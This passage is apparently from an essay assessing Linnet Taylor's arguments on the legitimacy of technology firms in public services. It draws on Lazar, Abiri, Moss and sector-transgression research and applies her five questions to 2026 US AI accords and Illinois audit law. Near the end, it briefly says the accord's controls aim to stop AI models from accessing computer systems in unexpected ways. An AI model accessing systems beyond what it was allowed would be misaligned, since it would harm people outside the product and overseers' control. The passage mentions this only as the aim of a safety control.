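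Anna Kondakhchyan of the Cash Learning Partnership, which works on financial technology in refugee services, asked how agencies could turn informed consent from a tick box into a meaningful process. She also asked what agencies should do if a partner used recipients' data to sell them unwanted services or refuse them useful ones. Taylor thinks this possibility prevents consent from being meaningful, because an agency that cannot guarantee its partner's conduct cannot tell recipients what they are agreeing to.

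The Signal Code, which a human rights group called the Signal Program published in 2018, begins with the duties of humanitarian agencies. Under the Code, an information activity is humanitarian only if it aims to prevent and relieve suffering, protect life and health, and ensure respect for the individual. The Code sets no separate standard for commercial partners. As Taylor interprets it, agencies are fully responsible for whatever companies do under their auspices, and the same requirements of transparency, accountability and ethics apply regardless of who started the project. She connects this with Raz's view that an authority gains legitimacy by serving people.

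Taylor concludes that a firm cannot derive legitimacy from a body whose mission it does not share. An aid agency that is not accountable to recipients can at least appeal to its humanitarian purpose, but its commercial partner exists to make a profit. Companies that do a government's work cannot rely on its legitimacy either, so they must offer other guarantees of good behaviour, such as public accountability.

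This argument puts too much weight on mission. A haulage company that delivers food for profit does not share the World Food Programme's purpose either, but few people would demand political legitimacy from it. A data company differs if it has discretion that the agency cannot easily supervise, such as over how to analyse people's records or what else to do with the results. Taylor comes close to this point when she says that commercial partners remain independent. If so, the Signal Code's single standard would work only where an agency really controls its partner.

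Taylor also says that an all-encompassing intervention is inevitably domination if people cannot withdraw from it. Republican theorists need not accept this, since on Pettit's account citizens' control can prevent even compulsory taxes from being domination. Her general rule is too broad, but her conclusion about aid recipients is sound because they can neither withdraw from the intervention nor control it.

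### Is individual consent enough?

Taylor argues that user consent is a hollow substitute for political consent. She is responding to a liberal argument, which came up in South Africa, that letting each person decide is the best protection against exploitation. Grant recipients there became "users" who had to let CPS use their data. Citizens who accept a state's authority receive entitlements as part of that relationship, but these citizens had to accept a company's terms to collect what the state already owed them. Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, describes a common view that consent to authority can be null if it is coerced or uninformed. On that view, the recipients' agreement had little force as consent.

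The reply is weaker in cases where consent is closer to free and informed. Contact-tracing apps built on Google and Apple's interface had to ask for consent, and people could ignore the system entirely. Taylor would still object that two companies were setting the terms of public health policy, so she needs a reason why even free and informed consent might not be enough, and Lazar gives several.

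A platform's users cannot consent on behalf of non-users who suffer from the misinformation or harassment it spreads. Once enough people have joined, one person's refusal changes little except that person's own access. Agreeing then shows only that someone would rather have the benefits of joining than live with the platform's effects without them.

Lazar also questions whether users give a platform authority by deciding to stay. If every available platform is awful, choosing one does not give it authority. For the choice to matter, the alternative would have to be well governed, so the argument from consent depends on some other account of good government. The argument would also let an irresponsible platform claim authority over its users merely because they could have chosen a responsible one.

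Finally, a company can obtain everyone's consent to a take-it-or-leave-it offer and still decide the terms on which people deal with one another. Lazar considers this incompatible with equality and collective self-determination. His argument goes beyond Taylor's framework. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he declines to rely on the republican idea of freedom, partly because it combines several distinct concerns in one value. Taylor could adopt the argument, but she would have to say that domination is not the only thing wrong with the firms' power.

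Lazar gives consent some weight. People who join a platform can be expected to know its rules, and if the rules are reasonable, their agreement gives the platform some authority over them. Lazar also accepts that a competent company trying to serve the public well may have temporary authority while better institutions are lacking.

Lazar's work suggests part of an answer to the question Taylor leaves open. Lazar compares democratic authorisation to consent and argues that it should be informed, public and open to withdrawal. If a town secretly appointed a hundred litter wardens and kept no record, none could show that they had authority to issue a fine, and the attempt to give them authority would fail. Lazar adds in the first lecture that people who could resist a ruler with little personal sacrifice, and choose not to, show at least some endorsement. By these standards, people could endorse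 a technology firm only if they knew what it was doing and had a realistic chance of stopping it.

### Sphere transgressions and public authorship

In *Sphere transgressions*, Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) argue that a firm's power may be illegitimate because of where it came from. They extend Sharon's argument about contact tracing to the expansion of large technology companies in general. They add a digital sphere to Walzer's spheres, in which companies may earn their position by merit. That merit gives them no claim to power in medicine, where need should decide who gets care, or in politics, where equal citizenship and the capacity to persuade should count.

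Protecting privacy does not answer Taylor's complaint. Google and Apple's contact-tracing system was privacy-friendly, which helped the companies gain a role in public health. Stevens and colleagues also assign some responsibility to the schools, hospitals and policymakers that seek out digital products, while Taylor treats that side of the problem mainly as a failure by governments.

They admit that the digital sphere is a heuristic and that digital technology may instead be part of every area of society. If so, it is harder to say which boundary a firm has crossed. Their account also doesn't fit content moderation well. Facebook does not obviously leave the digital sphere when it deletes a post from its own site, so a critic must first show that the site has become part of politics.

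Abiri argues that private AI power lacks public authorship. On this view, people accept rules as rightful when institutions that they recognise as speaking for them make and revise those rules. Companies can publish policies, hire professional decision-makers and offer appeals, but these measures only improve how they use their power and do not explain why they should have it. Abiri's argument therefore applies easily to content moderation, whether or not Facebook has entered a new sphere.

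Abiri defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful, which is close to the empirical legitimacy that Taylor rejects. Abiri cites research in China which found that the forms of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents. Abiri calls these forms "thin legality" and contrasts them with "thick legality", which includes public authorship. The terms resemble Taylor's, but her thin legitimacy concerns whether a firm obeys the law, while Abiri's thin legality concerns whether rules are public, stable and consistently applied.

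Taylor needs a version of public authorship that does not depend on what people believe. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* offers one. It argues that an institution has legitimate authority when it speaks and acts "in our name" and its rules can count as ours. Without this, authority may be tyrannical even if the governed consent and the procedures are fair. This account comes closer to thick legitimacy than the sphere account does, because it identifies what a firm would have to obtain from the public.

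It also raises the question of which public should write the rules. Lazar points out that platforms and states cover different populations, and that EU regulation can change a platform's practices for people who have no vote in the EU. Refugees who receive aid are even worse off, since they may have no institution that represents them to either the agency or its commercial partner.

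## Accountability and regulation

There are already two ways to hold firms accountable. Governments have to keep businesses within the law, and customers can leave a business if they dislike its effects on society. Taylor argues that neither has contained the technology giants and that each weakens the other.

The government's responsibility begins only when a firm breaks the law, and does not cover whether the firm acts in the public interest. Consumer choice does not help people who are affected by a firm but are not its customers. Both forms of accountability also focus on specific, visible acts, while Taylor worries more about a firm's ability to move into new sectors whenever it likes. One of her examples is Google, whose sister company Sidewalk Labs offered cities digital services in return for data on how people used public transport. Such a move need not break any law, and the passengers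 never chose the company.

This explanation shows that each route has a gap, but it does not fully show how one weakens the other. Perhaps each serves as an excuse, since a government can leave a firm alone on the grounds that unhappy customers may go elsewhere, and the firm can tell those customers that it obeys the law. Taylor also understates what the law can do, because a legislature can make harmful conduct illegal. Part of the problem is therefore delay, as a firm may work in a new field for years before any law covers it.

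Taylor argues that governments have given firms a part in writing the rules. By her account, company representatives made up most of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics, and its recommendations did not rule out any use of AI. The World Economic Forum led the design of the British government's 2019 guide to buying AI, and Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk contributed on an equal basis with officials. The guide favours "output-based requirements", which she says make it possible to treat homelessness as an analytics problem instead of a political one. Her European example is weakened by the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits several uses outright and so shows that the group did not stop legislators from setting limits later.

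### Five questions for firms

The British politician Tony Benn thought that people should ask anyone powerful what power they had, where they got it, whose interests they served, whom they answered to and "how can we get rid of you?" Following Shaw and Graham, who had already applied Benn's test to technology, Taylor adapts it for firms in the public sphere:

1. How does the firm's technology affect people at scale?
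2. Does a stated purpose limit what the firm does?
3. Does the firm have to answer for its effects at scale?
4. Can the public see and challenge its contracts?
5. Is there a limit on how long it will stay in the sector?

Taylor considers accountability most important because a firm that is accountable to nobody can decide for itself what counts as a good answer to the other questions. Her practical tests include whether the government can undo a partnership that turns out to harm the public, and whether officials and the public can read the risk assessments without having to ask for them. It also matters who receives complaints, since an independent agency may not treat them as urgent, while a minister may respond faster but be a partner in the project.

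Taylor's list has no equivalent of Benn's question about where power comes from, although that question is central to the argument about sphere transgressions. Her question about time limits is also weaker than Benn's about removal, because an end date helps only if the state has a replacement. CPS's contract in South Africa had an end date, and the Constitutional Court still had to extend it. Taylor recognises the difficulty, and writes that the more successful a firm's intervention is, the harder it is for the public to get rid of the firm.

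The questions can also give mixed results. Britain's agreement with Amazon did badly on openness, but it had an end date and either side could leave it. Taylor doesn't explain how to weigh a good answer against a bad one.

Taylor rejects one popular way of making accountability concrete, which is to test whether an algorithm is fair. She thinks the technology sector has a thin idea of fairness that ignores morality and politics. She draws this criticism from a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, which assesses and improves an imaginary algorithm for turning elderly people into slurry. She is interested in an alternative from Gürses and Dobbe, who would hold states accountable for inviting global technology firms to build public infrastructure.

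### What Taylor proposes

Taylor's first step is to make governments explicitly responsible for what happens to data that affects the whole population, whoever handles it. She points out that EU data protection law requires public authorities, but not corporations, to find a basis in law for their use of data. If governments were responsible for what firms did in public roles, watchdogs could press governments to disclose those activities and to stop firms from expanding beyond their original task.

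Taylor finds a possible model in a 2016 French law that created a category of "data of public interest" separate from personal data. As she describes it, the law requires firms to open such data for public use and compensates them for doing so. The law is mostly written for data that comes from partnerships with the state, so applying it to a platform's own data would extend it considerably.

Independent bodies would then review firms' technologies at the proposal, planning and operation stages. Taylor mentions public watchdogs, parliamentary committees, data regulators and commissions for particular sectors. States would also foster a wide debate about the just use of data, with help from activists, academics and think tanks. Taylor hopes that connecting this debate to bodies with power over firms will give people a way to grant or withdraw endorsement consent.

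Taylor takes an idea for trying out new technology from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's work on Japan. The Japanese government marked out zones where scientists and members of the public could encounter robots and find out whether the existing controls were adequate. If problems appear in such a zone, officials can apply existing rules, write new ones or end the experiment.

Rules for multinational firms also need to work across borders. For this, Taylor turns to global administrative law, a movement that holds states responsible for making non-state organisations accountable. She suggests that in humanitarian work, the aid agency and the receiving country's government should each appoint monitors, who would also check each other. This would give refugees two places to complain, though her Lebanese example suggests that neither would help them much.

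Taylor's proposals suit some of her three types of case better than others. The state can insist on a trial before it signs with a contractor. The same approach could work for hybrid arrangements such as Amazon's, but the government would have to set up a process that might restrict a company it had invited in, and Taylor says states have not shown that they are willing to do this. She considers firms that reach the public independently, through their own platforms, the hardest type to deal with. These firms act without a contract or invitation to which a government could attach conditions. She proposes that dedicated authorities scrutinize them systematically and report regularly to the public. A watchdog and civil society groups could do this work together, provided it was formal, funded and not dependent on activists.

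Libra, Facebook's planned currency, suggests that independent firms are not always the hardest to control. Regulators helped to stop it before launch, whereas health authorities had to accept Google and Apple's terms for contact tracing. A likely reason is that financial regulators were already used to vetting new products, while nobody had a comparable role over phone software in public health. This supports Taylor's remark that governments can learn from how they regulate financial markets and energy.

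A more basic weakness of trial zones is that, while officials can keep a robot in one district, some effects of data systems appear only when nearly everyone uses them. A trial in one South African province might have exposed the deductions from people's grants, but it could not have shown how dependent the state would become on CPS once the company was paying grants nationwide.

Taylor also writes that robots will receive endorsement consent if people come to see them as a positive addition to society. This standard is close to the popular approval she rejects when a company claims it. A trial would need to show that participants liked the technology, understood it and could have stopped it.

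### Relying on the state

All of this depends on governments. Taylor presents evidence, including the British and Frontex refusals to disclose documents, that governments shield firms, so it is not obvious why they would create powerful watchdogs to examine the same companies.

A state is made up of separate institutions that can check one another. South Africa's Constitutional Court imposed public duties on CPS while the welfare agency let its dependence on the firm grow, and the EU's highest court struck down data-transfer arrangements that European officials had approved. Both courts acted after someone outside government complained. Taylor's watchdogs could work in the same way if a parliament first gave them legal powers and secure funding.

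Taylor considers the objection that her approach can't work under authoritarian governments, which may not care about protecting people from corporate power. She replies that the objection fully applies to only a minority of states, since even authoritarian rulers have some need to justify themselves. She thinks demands for legitimacy could help governments in developing democracies assert themselves against multinationals. But she accepts that the approach offers little to citizens of genuinely authoritarian states, where resistance has to deal with authoritarianism first. This is a large concession, because she also says some of the most visible problems with public technology occur in these states.

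Another objection is that firms already have an interest in behaving ethically, because they will not survive otherwise. Taylor accepts this for a neighbourhood business that its customers can watch. But a multinational's power over data is largely invisible, and the firm faces intense competition and shareholders who want rapid growth. She concludes that these pressures leave the firm with no incentive, or even ability, to understand its effects at scale.

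Reputation can improve corporate conduct that users notice and care about. Google and Apple limited what apps could do with contact-tracing data, and presumably knew that people would refuse a system they saw as spying. Reputation is a much weaker check on how a company affects welfare policy or elections, because few people can trace those effects back to the firm.

Even when governments are willing to regulate, the regulators they create may lack legitimacy too. Moss's *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* (2025) examines the model that Britain, the EU and Australia favour, in which politicians set broad aims and independent experts decide the details. Governments expect digital regulators to act before the evidence is complete and to adapt as technology changes. This gives unelected officials more discretion and takes them further from what the legislature authorised. Governments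 also expect regulators to cooperate with companies, which increases the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The bodies Taylor wants would be especially exposed to these problems, because they would have to assess technologies that firms had only proposed, probably using the firms' own information.

Moss agrees with Haggart and Keller that regulation by democratic governments is more legitimate than self-regulation, and does not want to return regulation to the companies. Moss would not give the decisions to politicians either, because they usually lack the expertise and might threaten free speech. Instead, Moss proposes that regulators justify their decisions to the public, and that members of the public have the power to test those justifications and help shape them. Taylor also favours public deliberation, but mainly as a check on firms. Moss's argument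 gives her a reason to apply it to regulators as well.

### Sector transgressions

*Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), a later report by Taylor and colleagues for the European Artificial Intelligence Fund, looks more closely at how firms enter public services. It uses the term "sector transgressions" for firms' involvement in fields where their business models, practices and ethics do not match those of the people already there. It covers moves during the pandemic into health, education, security, transport, payments and identity. Some of the companies came from defence and intelligence, according to the European AI Fund's *Summary of Tech & Covid reporting*.

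The report describes a problem of supply, in which firms seized an opportunity, and a problem of demand, in which the emergency made it possible to privatise or delegate public functions in new ways. It offers campaigners a method of "naming, blaming and claiming", in which they identify a transgression, establish who is responsible, and press a claim through lawsuits, documentation and publicity.

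This is a change of emphasis from the 2021 article, in which Taylor complained that the existing system makes rights organisations police firms without access to what happens inside them. She also thought it unfair to rely on whistleblowers, who risk their careers to do work the state should do. The method in *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* is more practical while governments remain unwilling to act, but it still leaves much of the burden on rights organisations and whistleblowers, despite her earlier objections.

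Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?*, explain why campaigners struggle. During the pandemic, EU governments relaxed controls on private provision of public services, which made the transgressions legal. Governments also found large-scale commercial infrastructure cheap and efficient, and became more willing to accept dependence on it, while public resistance declined. This is a serious problem for legal accountability, because a government that acts only when firms break the law can remove the grounds for action by changing the rules.

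Taylor and colleagues add that privacy and data protection became tools in these moves. A firm that complies with privacy law can appear to have answered its critics when they were actually asking whether it should perform the public function at all. The British health department had argued similarly about the Amazon contract.

*Transgressive Tech*, published by Routledge in May 2026, takes the idea beyond Europe, with chapters on large technology companies in Indian payments, "super-apps" in Indonesia, and Covid apps that displaced Colombia's public health surveillance system. The closing chapter, which Routledge lists under Taylor's name, is *A system error has occurred*. The aim in its subtitle, reclaiming the public governance of technology, is also the aim of the whole book.

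One contributor, Vidushi Marda, questions the focus on transgressions, arguing that regulators should look less at the moment a firm crosses into a sector and more at how firms create the public demand they then meet. In Marda's account, companies invent new needs around essential services and define them so that only technology can satisfy them. Marda attributes the concentration of power seen in the pandemic mainly to earlier structural changes in several countries in South and South-East Asia, rather than to the emergency itself.

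If Marda is right, a review that begins when a firm proposes a product comes too late, because officials have already accepted the firm's description of the problem. Taylor's example of the British procurement guide supports this view, since companies helped decide how officials would describe what they needed to buy. None of Taylor's five questions is about who first decided that a service needed the technology. A regulator could add that question, but it would then have to examine lobbying and early advice to government as well as contracts.

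### Two arrangements from 2026

Two recent American measures would make AI companies more accountable. Taylor's article predates both, but her questions help show how much the measures would change.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

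In December the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters story, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

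The accord partly addresses the question about effects at scale. The planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which could harm people who never used the product. They do not cover slower effects on politics or public services. The companies will answer to their own boards and to auditors they hire, and because their pledge is voluntary, they can abandon it. The December commitments do not limit a company's purposes, open its government contracts to challenge or restrict how long it may work in a sector.

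Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law was signed in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

This is a better answer to Taylor's question about accountability, because an elected legislature imposed the duty and a company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. How well it answers her question about effects at scale depends on what the auditors examine. Auditors who only check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures will learn little about how its models affect the public.

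An audit requirement covers how a company develops AI, but Taylor also asks which public functions the company may take on and on what terms. The requirement therefore leaves her other three questions unanswered. A developer could, for example, pass its audit every year and still run a state's welfare payments under a contract that recipients are not allowed to read.
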